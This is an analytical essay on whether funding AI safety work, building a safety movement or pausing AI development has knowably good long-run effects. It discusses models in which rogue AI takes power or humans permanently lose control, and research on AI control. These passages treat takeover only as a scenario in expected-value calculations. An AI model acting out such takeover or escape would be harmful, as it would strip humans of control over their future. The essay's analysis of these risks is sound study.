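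For example, suppose the simplest effect of an act is a benefit of 1 unit, each further step halves an effect's expected size, and each step has three times as many effects as the one before. At the fifth step there are 81 effects worth a sixteenth of a unit each, or about 5 units if they all point the same way. If each is independent and equally likely to be good or bad, their total averages zero and is typically about 0.56 units in either direction. But if 60% of them are harmful, the net harm is about 1 unit, which cancels the simple benefit. A donor who doesn't know whether 40% or 60% are harmful therefore can't tell whether these effects double the benefit or remove it.

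Christiano would be right if the number of effects grew more slowly than our credence in each one fell. If each step had one effect, instead of three times as many as the step before, the effect at the fifth step would be worth only a sixteenth of a unit. Such slow growth is plausible for many everyday decisions, where we can also see later whether our simple reasoning worked. Nobody has a way to count an act's effects on the next million years, so we don't know whether their number grows that slowly.

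It is also hard to say which arguments are simple. "Safety research makes AI safer" looks like one step, but the grant needed six steps to do any good. "A reassuring test leads a company to release a dangerous system" seems to need fewer. If we trust arguments with fewer steps, we may have more reason to believe in the harm than in the benefit. The simplest argument of all, that malaria nets save children's lives, is strong for the next few years, but as we saw, it doesn't establish whether the total effect is good or bad.

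### The optimizer's curse

Donors usually compare many grants and choose the one with the highest estimate. This creates a bias that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the highest is probably too high, because overestimating a grant makes it more likely to rank first.

Suppose ten grants are each worth exactly 10 units, and the donor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 17.7. With a hundred grants, it will average about 22.5, but the winner is still worth only 10, so considering more options increases the donor's average disappointment.

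The errors compound when an argument has many steps. If the donor overestimates each of six probabilities by 50%, her estimate of the grant's value will be more than eleven times too high. Speculative proposals will therefore tend to top a list ranked by estimated value, even if they are no better than the rest. This supports part of Christiano's advice. We should be more suspicious of a huge estimate that depends on many guesses than of a modest one based on trials.

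The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average value of similar grants, and to move it further if the estimate is less reliable. If true values have a variance of σ² around an average *m*, and the errors have a variance of τ², then with normal distributions the adjusted estimate is

*m* + (estimate − *m*) × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

For a speculative grant, the errors might have three times the standard deviation of the true values. The fraction is then 1/10, so an estimate of +3 becomes 0.9*m* + 0.3. If the average grant of this kind does no net good or harm, *m* is 0 and the adjusted value is +0.3. This is a tenth of the original estimate, but the donor should still make the grant if it costs less than 0.3.

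To use the formula, though, she has to know *m*, and she has no record of past grants' long-run effects from which to calculate it. If *m* could be anywhere from −1 to +1, the adjusted value runs from −0.6 to +1.2, and it is positive only if *m* is above about −0.33. She would have to know roughly how often work of this kind has backfired, and how badly, before she could use her estimate of this grant to decide whether to make it.

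## Building a movement for AI safety

A donor could look at the AI safety movement's record to find out how often work on AI safety backfires. Its members have spent more than twenty years warning about advanced AI and recruiting people to make it safer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the movement has mostly worked behind the scenes and how its members now disagree about whether to seek broad public support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposes the recent efforts to turn it into a popular movement.

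Some of the people who took early warnings about AI seriously went on to found or fund the companies that now build the most powerful AI, so recruiting more people to prevent a catastrophe may not be as clearly good as it sounds. Anthony DiGiovanni uses this history as evidence for the much more general claim that we are clueless about every choice we might make for the sake of its total consequences.

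### DiGiovanni's three premises

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument from unawareness in three premises. They concern preferences based only on an impartial comparison of all the possible consequences of two acts, A and B.

1. The normative premise is that we can justify such a preference for A only if we expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that some rule of thumb favours A.
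2. The conceptual premise is that if we understand the possible consequences too coarsely, we have no grounds to expect that A's value is higher than B's, lower or the same. The two acts are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise is that, because of unawareness, we understand the consequences of every pair of acts that coarsely.

He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one act to another because of its total consequences. We can still have other reasons to choose, such as honesty or compassion.

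The first premise requires only that we have more reason to expect one answer than the other from our idealised selves, not that we know what they would think. The second premise has two parts. One part denies that we should give acts exact expected values. The other addresses people who never use exact numbers but think they can always make a best guess about which act is better. DiGiovanni considers this second part and the normative premise the most promising targets for critics, and admits to being relatively confused about both.

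### A model with four futures

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the argument to a person deciding whether to work on *AI control* (preventing AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful goals). This work has effects similar to those of movement-building. The person hopes to inspire others to work on safety, but worries that these recruits would have done more good elsewhere.

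The model assumes that the world will soon settle into one of four futures, and that the work matters only by changing their probabilities. In the first three, a civilisation from Earth permanently adopts one set of values and then settles space. The values are those of AI systems that have taken power from humans ("rogue"), of relatively benevolent humans, or of relatively malevolent ones. The fourth future covers everything else, including a war that prevents anyone on Earth from settling space. DiGiovanni gives these ranges:

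| Future | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Control research could make a rogue future more likely by helping companies build powerful AI sooner or by making them complacent. The values vary so much because each label covers very different worlds. For example, rogue AI might fill space with paperclips, or it might leave 1% of space to humans. Suppose the first outcome is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If we can't narrow the weight on the second outcome beyond a range of 20% to 80%, the value of a rogue future is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

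DiGiovanni works through three pairs of cases, all within his ranges. Each cell below shows the change in percentage points times the value, and the last column shows their sum, in hundredths of a unit.

| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 2.0 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | +0.58 |
| 2 | −2 × 0.7 | +1 × 0.2 | +0.1 × −0.2 | +0.9 × 0 | −1.22 |
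| 3 | −0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −1 × 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 4 | +0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.10 |
| 6 | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.16 × −0.2 | −0.03 |

Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the value of a benevolent human future, so comparing them tests outcome robustness. Given the other numbers in those rows, the work does good only if that future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent human one, and most of the rest goes to other futures, which are worth nothing in these cases.

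The remaining cases test implementation robustness. In case 3 the work makes a rogue future less likely, and in case 4 it makes one more likely. If the probability moves to or from the "other" futures, as it does here, the work has to reduce the chance of a rogue future by more than 0.4 points to do any good. In both cases 5 and 6 the work lowers that chance by 0.2 points, but in case 6 most of that probability goes to other futures that are worse than a rogue one. The work does good only if at least three eighths of the 0.2 points goes to the benevolent future.

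### Why such wide ranges?

DiGiovanni admits that he made these numbers up, because he thinks we have no reason to choose narrower ranges. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. They think no reasonable representor includes a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they badly underestimate how such efforts could backfire.

It is hard to narrow the ranges by dividing the futures more finely, because ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and we would still have to imagine particular worlds within each to say how good it is. DiGiovanni gives the example of advocacy for the welfare of digital minds. Even if we knew that the public wanted tight control over AI and that AI systems cooperated with people who treated them well, we couldn't say whether the advocacy would do more good by preventing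 cruelty than harm by reducing human control over AI.

His other reason is that the considerations we know about may be a biased sample. People who want to act may be quicker to think of reasons for acting, while cautious people may think of more dangers. Members of a small movement also tend to read the same authors and copy each other's conclusions. We can't assume that these biases cancel out. Finding a new danger should change our view of the dangers we haven't found, but it's hard to say by how much.

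In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, a participant asked how he decides which probability functions belong in the representor. He replied that he tries to set credences as an orthodox Bayesian would, and includes several functions when the choice among them seems arbitrary. The participant then asked whether worries about biased sampling could justify only a limited range, since we can estimate how much such biases matter. This challenge seems fair, because the six cases show that the sign can change if the ranges are right, but not that someone who knows the field well must accept those ranges.

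### What recruits would otherwise have done

A movement achieves most of its results by changing what other people do, so we have to subtract the value of whatever its recruits would have done instead. Suppose a recruiter persuades a doctor to work on AI policy and, for simplicity, that her new work does 5 units of good on every probability function. If the long-run effect of her medical career could be anything from 20 units of harm to 20 of good, her switch does anything from 15 units of harm to 25 of good.

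DiGiovanni notes that, under his own rule, preventing someone else's act whose sign is unknown can make the sign of our own act unknown, since on some probability functions we have prevented something very good. Recruiting people into a movement prevents the work they would otherwise have done, so we could be clueless about recruitment even if all the movement's own projects were clearly beneficial. The problem would be smaller if recruits came from jobs with little long-run effect, but the people a movement most wants are those who would have been influential elsewhere.

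### Warnings and the founding of the AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He wanted to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and only later decided it would probably be disastrous by default. The institute began to warn about AI, and its annual conferences, the Singularity Summits, attracted researchers and investors.

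Two of the researchers were Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. The journalist Cade Metz reported in *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021) that Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then invested in their new company, DeepMind. Legg already took the danger seriously, and in a 2011 interview he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century".

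Fear of AI also influenced the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted it $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board.

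In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and weren't confident it would go well. It also argues that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became interested in the danger of AI through Yudkowsky's writing. He invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic, because he was glad a company focused on safety existed but it was also another company building the technology.

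In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew at first hand how OpenAI began, so his statement is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced its founders. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much less reliable, because he may have been teasing a critic. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch did enormous damage to humanity's chances of survival.

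### When safety research improves products

The movement's research may also have sped up AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot, and after about 900 choices the robot had learned to do a backflip.

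OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it that November. Researchers worried about safety had developed a technique that made a commercial product much more useful, and the product's success encouraged other companies to invest.

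In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends his decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He accepts that it made AI more useful and so probably sped up progress, but thinks the effect was small because companies could have got similar results by training models on examples of good answers. He also argues that researchers needed a basic method working before they could study harder problems, though he warns against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on safety. His argument is plausible, but he has more reason than anyone to believe it, and nobody can test how long a replacement would have taken.

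### What would have happened without the movement

Letters, emails and funding records show that fear of AI helped motivate people who founded and funded the leading companies. They don't show when someone would have built powerful AI if nobody had warned about it. Fear of AI doesn't seem to have motivated several important developments in the field. Google had started its own deep-learning project by 2011. In 2012 researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips, which persuaded much of the industry to invest. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

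OpenAI staff found that language models improve reliably with size, and used this to justify building much larger ones. Several of these staff later founded Anthropic. Without them, other companies might have built such models some years later. Anthropic, which was founded out of concern for safety, says it had trained a first version of its model Claude by spring 2022, before ChatGPT made such products popular, but chose not to release it then.

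A full account should also include what the movement has achieved for safety. Without it, the leading companies might have had fewer safety researchers, and governments might have been slower to test AI models. Suppose the movement brought dangerous AI forward by up to three years, that each year of acceleration raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the movement's safety work lowered the risk by between one and three points. Its net effect would then be somewhere between raising the risk by two points and lowering it by three. Historians could narrow some of these ranges by interviewing the people involved, but not the range for safety work, because nobody knows which of that work will turn out to matter.

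Even if we knew whether the movement's past work did more good than harm, we wouldn't necessarily know what to fund now. In 2010, a warning about AI could draw the attention of an investor who had hardly considered it. Investors have since heard about AI from many other people, so another book about its dangers will probably do less harm in that way. But some people suggest that the movement's writing could do harm in another way, by teaching AI models how a dangerous AI is supposed to behave, which the models then imitate. Nobody could have tested this worry in 2010, and it is still unclear how serious it is.

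### What past reversals are evidence of

DiGiovanni argues from cases like these that we should expect more reversals because there have already been so many. He and others give further examples. Campaigners persuaded people to eat less beef before noticing that many would eat chicken instead, and more than a hundred chickens must be killed to provide as much meat as one cow. In medieval Europe, someone who wanted to improve the far future might have helped spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science.

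Ben West, who has been involved in effective altruism for over a decade, disputed the recent examples in *AMA*. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the risk that drawing attention to a danger makes it worse. West remembers someone telling him at a 2015 conference that MIRI was doing more harm than good for this reason. He thinks he first read about the beef problem in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. So at least some people knew of these dangers early, and those who took the risk may simply have misjudged its size. He also doubts that most people who spread early warnings about AI were confident of doing good.

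West adds that effective altruists used to talk constantly about finding a hugely important cause that nobody had thought of, and have now mostly stopped. Apart from some work on extreme suffering and unusual decision theories, conference discussions today sound to him like a more precise version of what people said in 2016. He thinks effective altruists have learned more about how likely the old hypotheses are but have added few new ones. He allows that they may be bad at this research, or that the next big discovery may not have happened yet.

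DiGiovanni replied that people had been only *coarsely aware* of the dangers. They knew that publicity might backfire but hadn't pictured the particular ways it would, so they gave the danger too little weight. He counts this as evidence for his induction. It supports his claim that a rough outline of the future isn't enough to judge an act by. But if people already had the right hypotheses in outline, the same examples give us less reason to expect wholly unfamiliar ones. Someone who has underestimated a known danger can also give it more weight next time.

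Another participant suggested looking back a thousand years instead of ten. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while trying to make people immortal, and they could hardly have assigned a probability to modern warfare. Someone replied that researchers who study historical persistence generally find weaker effects than one might expect, but accepted that having few recent reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

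The examples also leave out how often a new consideration failed to reverse anything. Suppose people examined ten considerations and found five reversals. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next consideration a 50% chance of being a reversal, but only about 6% if they found those five among a hundred. People remember reversals and write about them but soon forget considerations that changed little, so the true rate is probably lower than the examples suggest.

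If each new consideration has an independent 10% chance of reversing our verdict and ten remain to be found, the chance that today's verdict is the one we end up with is only about 55%. Independent reversals like these can bring that chance close to 50%, but not below it. It falls below 50% only if our first impressions are systematically wrong, for example because we mainly notice reasons to act. DiGiovanni thinks we can't rule out such a bias or say how strong it is. If the chance that our verdict is right could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, and being wrong does as much harm as being right does good, the record leaves us clueless. The movement's history seems to justify lowering our confidence in many verdicts towards 50%, but whether the range should extend below 50% depends on how seriously we take the possibility of bias.

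### Why ordinary decisions escape

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, asks why this argument doesn't apply to ordinary life, where people are also unaware of many possibilities. Greaves raised a similar difficulty for her own account. People who considered emigrating to America in the 1700s had to choose in very unfamiliar circumstances, and had only one chance. We don't usually say that they had no reason to prefer either option.

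DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. An act's consequences are too coarse to compare when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone eating a sandwich can't list every way it might kill her, but she has good reason to ignore the possibilities she hasn't thought of, because she understands sandwiches well and has eaten thousands of them safely. We have neither that understanding nor that experience when we try to improve the whole future. DiGiovanni suspects that the emigrants may also have been clueless if they were trying to benefit people far in the future.

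*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay responding to DiGiovanni, objects that it is unclear where a person's understanding stops being good enough for her to trust her best guess. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem but thinks every attempt to promote the impartial good lies beyond that point. Cases can lie beyond a vague boundary, just as some people are bald even though no precise number of hairs makes someone bald. But the vagueness makes it harder to be sure that every attempt to improve the future falls on the same side, since some attempts have much simpler aims than others.

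Ngo also defends choosing without an explicit model. People evolved an instinct for honesty because honesty helped them cooperate, and they could reasonably trust that instinct long before anyone understood evolution. He thinks people who want humanity's future to go well can trust such instincts too. DiGiovanni replies that these instincts evolved to help small groups cooperate. People can't see whether honesty improves a civilisation run by machines the way they could see whether it worked in a village.

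Similarly, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis points to forecasters who predict complicated political events better than chance, and infers that our guesses about which acts do good are probably better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence for this. But he adds that our guesses may also depend on things unrelated to the truth, such as which dangers interest us, and he sees no clear way to weigh that against the record. Lewis's forecasters, like Friedman's, answer questions whose answers are soon known. Their record is much stronger evidence that they can predict how soon a law will pass than that they can predict whether it will make the next million years better.

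### What would end cluelessness

Ngo thinks that some of the AI safety movement's actions have backfired and others have succeeded, and that people can draw general lessons from both. He compares the movement to an adolescent who is gaining a lot of experience, and suggests that most of its eventual value may come from what it learns. DiGiovanni asks why this should be more likely than two alternatives: that the harm already done will outweigh everything else, or that the movement will soon make equally important decisions while still knowing too little.

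To find out where they differ, Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether we would still be clueless about founding an AI safety movement if we understood social and political change as well as economists understood the economy in the twentieth century. DiGiovanni said we would, because a movement that succeeds in making the far future better is too unlike the cases that a theory of such change would be based on.

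He returned to the question in *AMA*, when a participant proposed a theory specifically about movements that try to shape powerful technologies. He suspected that we would still be clueless even with it, though he found it hard to imagine how good the theory would be. He thinks cluelessness is mostly a lack of knowledge that better theories could in principle supply. We would need enough information about the universe, and enough sound reasoning about it, for our comparison of two acts to stop depending on arbitrary choices. We wouldn't have to observe the far future, or even test the theory by experiment.

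DiGiovanni thinks this standard is very hard to meet. Successful forecasts over a few years wouldn't show that a theory was precise enough about the far future, even if AI made such forecasts far more accurate. If we relied on argument instead, the theory would have to capture an enormous number of interacting causes and still be simple enough to use. A sufficiently advanced AI might manage this, but it might also fail, because the evidence may not settle which probabilities to start from, or because some relevant facts, such as whether someone is simulating our world, may be unknowable.

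His position is less absolute than his conclusion suggests, because what counts as too coarse can change as people learn. He guesses that we are getting slightly better at predicting long-run outcomes, because rapid progress in AI makes us better placed than any earlier generation to reason about what will shape the far future.

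## Slowing AI development

People who agree that AI will soon determine humanity's future can still disagree about whether to slow its development. Some want more time to make AI safe, while others want superintelligence soon because a well-behaved one could cure diseases and protect us from other dangers.

In 2026 an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), reports Amodei's view that slower progress could allow a year or two to align AI systems, understand how they work and test them. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they had each paused some of their training for two weeks or more. The US government refused to slow the industry, and the Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

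The AI Futures Project has described four ways to slow a leading company. A government could stop it from improving its best models for a while. It could require the company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research. It could make the company's researchers use models that are nine months old. Or it could have outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company and cap it at, say, 1% a month.

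### How a delay could help or harm

The main reason to slow AI development is to give safety researchers more time before anyone builds a superhuman system. Their work may also become more useful as such a system gets closer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that researchers will then be more certain which kind of AI they have to make safe, whereas experiments on the wrong kind may teach them little. Governments could use the time to hire inspectors and learn how to monitor data centres.

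But computer hardware would keep improving during a pause, and the spare computing power, or *hardware overhang*, could make later progress more sudden. In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months, and its research speed grows with the square root of the computing power it uses for research. After a one-year pause it would have four times as much computing power, so its research would run twice as fast. A regulator could prevent the jump by cutting the share of computing power used for research from half to an eighth, but would then have to keep controlling the company after the pause. Cheaper hardware would also let more groups build dangerous systems, including some that can't afford safety staff.

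In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists many other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military, where the public would see less of it and a small group could more easily use it to seize power. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterwards. A pause that came too early might look pointless, making people less willing to accept another when it mattered. During a pause, we would also remain exposed to other dangers that more advanced AI could have helped us control.

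These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause would be short. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. An international ban could last much longer, but Bostrom thinks it could become permanent or lead to a global totalitarian system.

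Competition also makes the effect of limiting resources hard to predict. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. A limit on chips could therefore delay human-level AI and still increase the risk of catastrophe.

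### Does faster growth make us safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological progress can lower existential risk even if it creates new dangers. Nuclear weapons would remain dangerous even if nobody invented anything else, yet many economists had compared progress with a world in which stopping was perfectly safe. This kind of danger is called *state risk*, and it builds up for as long as we stay in a dangerous situation. If a level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, spending twenty years at that level adds about 2%, and passing through it in ten years adds about 1%. Aschenbrenner's earlier model also predicts a shift towards safety as people get richer, and faster growth brings that shift forward.

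*Transition risk*, or step risk, comes from trying something new, such as switching on the first superintelligence. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accept that faster growth increases transition risk if the risk per year rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This could happen if people no longer had time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

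Suppose a stage of development takes one year at normal speed, and that doubling the speed quadruples the transition risk per year. At *g* times the normal speed, the stage takes 1/*g* years. If state risk is *a* per year and transition risk at normal speed is *b* per year, the total risk from the stage is roughly

*a*/*g* + *b* × *g*.

The table shows this total for two combinations of *a* and *b*.

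| Speed | State risk 0.1%, transition risk 0.4% | State risk 0.4%, transition risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| Normal | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Double | 0.85% | 0.40% |

The safest speed is half speed in the first case and double speed in the second. Stopping altogether is not the safest option in either case, because state risk would then build up forever.

A short pause in AI development could reduce total risk even if stopping forever would not. Two years at a state risk of 0.1% a year add only 0.2 percentage points, and safety research might remove more than that. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes that pausing AI merely lengthens our exposure to danger, but its argument only counts against stopping forever. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper considers an acceleration that affects all kinds of technology equally, so its result doesn't show whether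 slowing AI while safety research continues would make us safer.

Whether slowing down is better also depends on how high the risk will rise before it falls. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if we are fairly safe now, and further progress means crossing a high "risk mountain", stagnation might be better. If today's risk is 0.01% a year and crossing the mountain carries a 30% risk, we could stagnate for more than 3,000 years before running the same total risk. Someone who thinks the other side is permanently safe would still want to cross eventually, but would have plenty of time to prepare.

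### When a delay breaks even

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the risk from superintelligent AI with the other risks we would face while waiting to build it. It assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Based on figures from Ord's *The Precipice*, it puts the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters at about 0.003% a year, so a year of research removes about 300 times as much risk as these dangers add.

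Technologies that don't exist yet could add much more risk. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future human-made dangers come to about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is still less than 0.1% a year. But much of it could fall within a ten-year delay if the delay meant that anyone could make a deadly virus before a superintelligence existed to defend us.

We can use a smaller benefit from research to see what a delay requires. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if companies go ahead now, and a five-year delay would reduce this to 18%. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risk, which until then is *h* per year. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% without the delay, and with it

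(1 − *h*)⁵ × 82%.

The two are equal when *h* is about 0.49% a year, or 39% over a century. The delay is better if other risks are lower than that. Ord's figures come to about 0.09% a year, and at that rate the delay raises humanity's chance from 80% to about 81.6%.

The assumed two-point reduction in AI risk is the weak point. With other risks at 0.09% a year, the delay has to lower AI risk by at least 0.36 points to be worthwhile. But it might raise AI risk, by creating a hardware overhang or giving the lead to careless developers. If the delay could do anything from raising AI risk by one point to lowering it by four, humanity's chance with the delay is between 78.6% and 83.6%. We can't say whether that chance is better than 80%, even if we know the other risks exactly.

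The estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* strongly favour delaying AI. Even so, the paper doesn't list slowing AI among the actions it calls "robustly positive", since a delay could create an overhang or leave us exposed to other dangerous technologies.

### People who die while we wait

Bostrom argues for a much shorter delay, but he considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching now would lengthen people's lives on average unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

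If we can also wait, we have to compare the deaths during the delay with the improvement in safety. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p* and falls continuously at a rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate, 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Bostrom shows that expected remaining life is longest if we wait

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

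years, or launch immediately if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% of its level a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, because people die in the meantime and the launch hardly gets safer. A delay of a few years is enough if progress is very fast. Bostrom also adjusts the model for people who value the near future more or dislike gambling with their lives, and these adjustments often lengthen the best delay.

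Old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Not all of them will agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The answer changes greatly if we care only about whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths then don't count against waiting, since new generations replace the people who die, and only the risk of existential catastrophe does. Under the rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which takes this approach, we should wait until the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly risk from other existential dangers. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its level each year, while other existential risks are 0.09% a year.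 Bostrom's calculation for living people gives a delay of 8 months, but Binder's rule gives about 30 years.

So people who accept the same forecasts can still disagree by decades about when to launch. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled which standard is right. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work.

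### Early or late?

Bostrom thinks developers should reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could test the finished system directly and use it to speed up their own work. He expects rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

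Gan's model usually favours an earlier pause. It covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, on which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. A month's pause is worth taking if

*m* × *A* > *w*,

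where *m* is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger from operating the current system for another month. *A* is a cumulative hazard, so its value of 1.386 at the beginning corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. With *m* at 0.086, the benefit of the first month is about 0.119 and its cost only 0.002. By about month 16, the current system is so dangerous, and so little danger is still ahead, that a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

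If the company pauses for the first twelve months and moves its capability research to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. A later start can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings stop applying. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is about month 9. But starting then still leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at the beginning, so a badly timed pause would still achieve most of the benefit.

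Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about when AI becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's main models, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so researchers can study a finished system without adding to that risk. Gan assumes that a powerful system is dangerous whenever anyone operates it. If researchers can reliably contain such a system, the late pause looks much better.

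Gan also shows that much depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, a regulator promises to keep the total risk below about 5% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final system would exceed that risk limit by a factor of 57, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

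### Is the long run a reason to delay?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. Galaxies are slowly moving out of our reach, so each year of delay loses perhaps one part in 10 billion of the resources humanity could ever use. In the break-even example, a five-year delay raised humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points. If the future is good and its value is proportional to those resources, the gain from that delay is about 30 million times the loss.

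Critics object that a future under AI control might also have value. To include this in the example, we can give a future under human control a value of 1, a future under AI control a value of *M*, and any other catastrophe a value of 0. The delay makes human control 1.6 percentage points more likely and AI control 2.1 points less likely. The changes differ in size because some of the other catastrophes happen before anyone launches a superintelligence. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if *M* is below about 0.78, so someone who thinks the AI future might be nearly as good as ours can't be sure that the delay is good.

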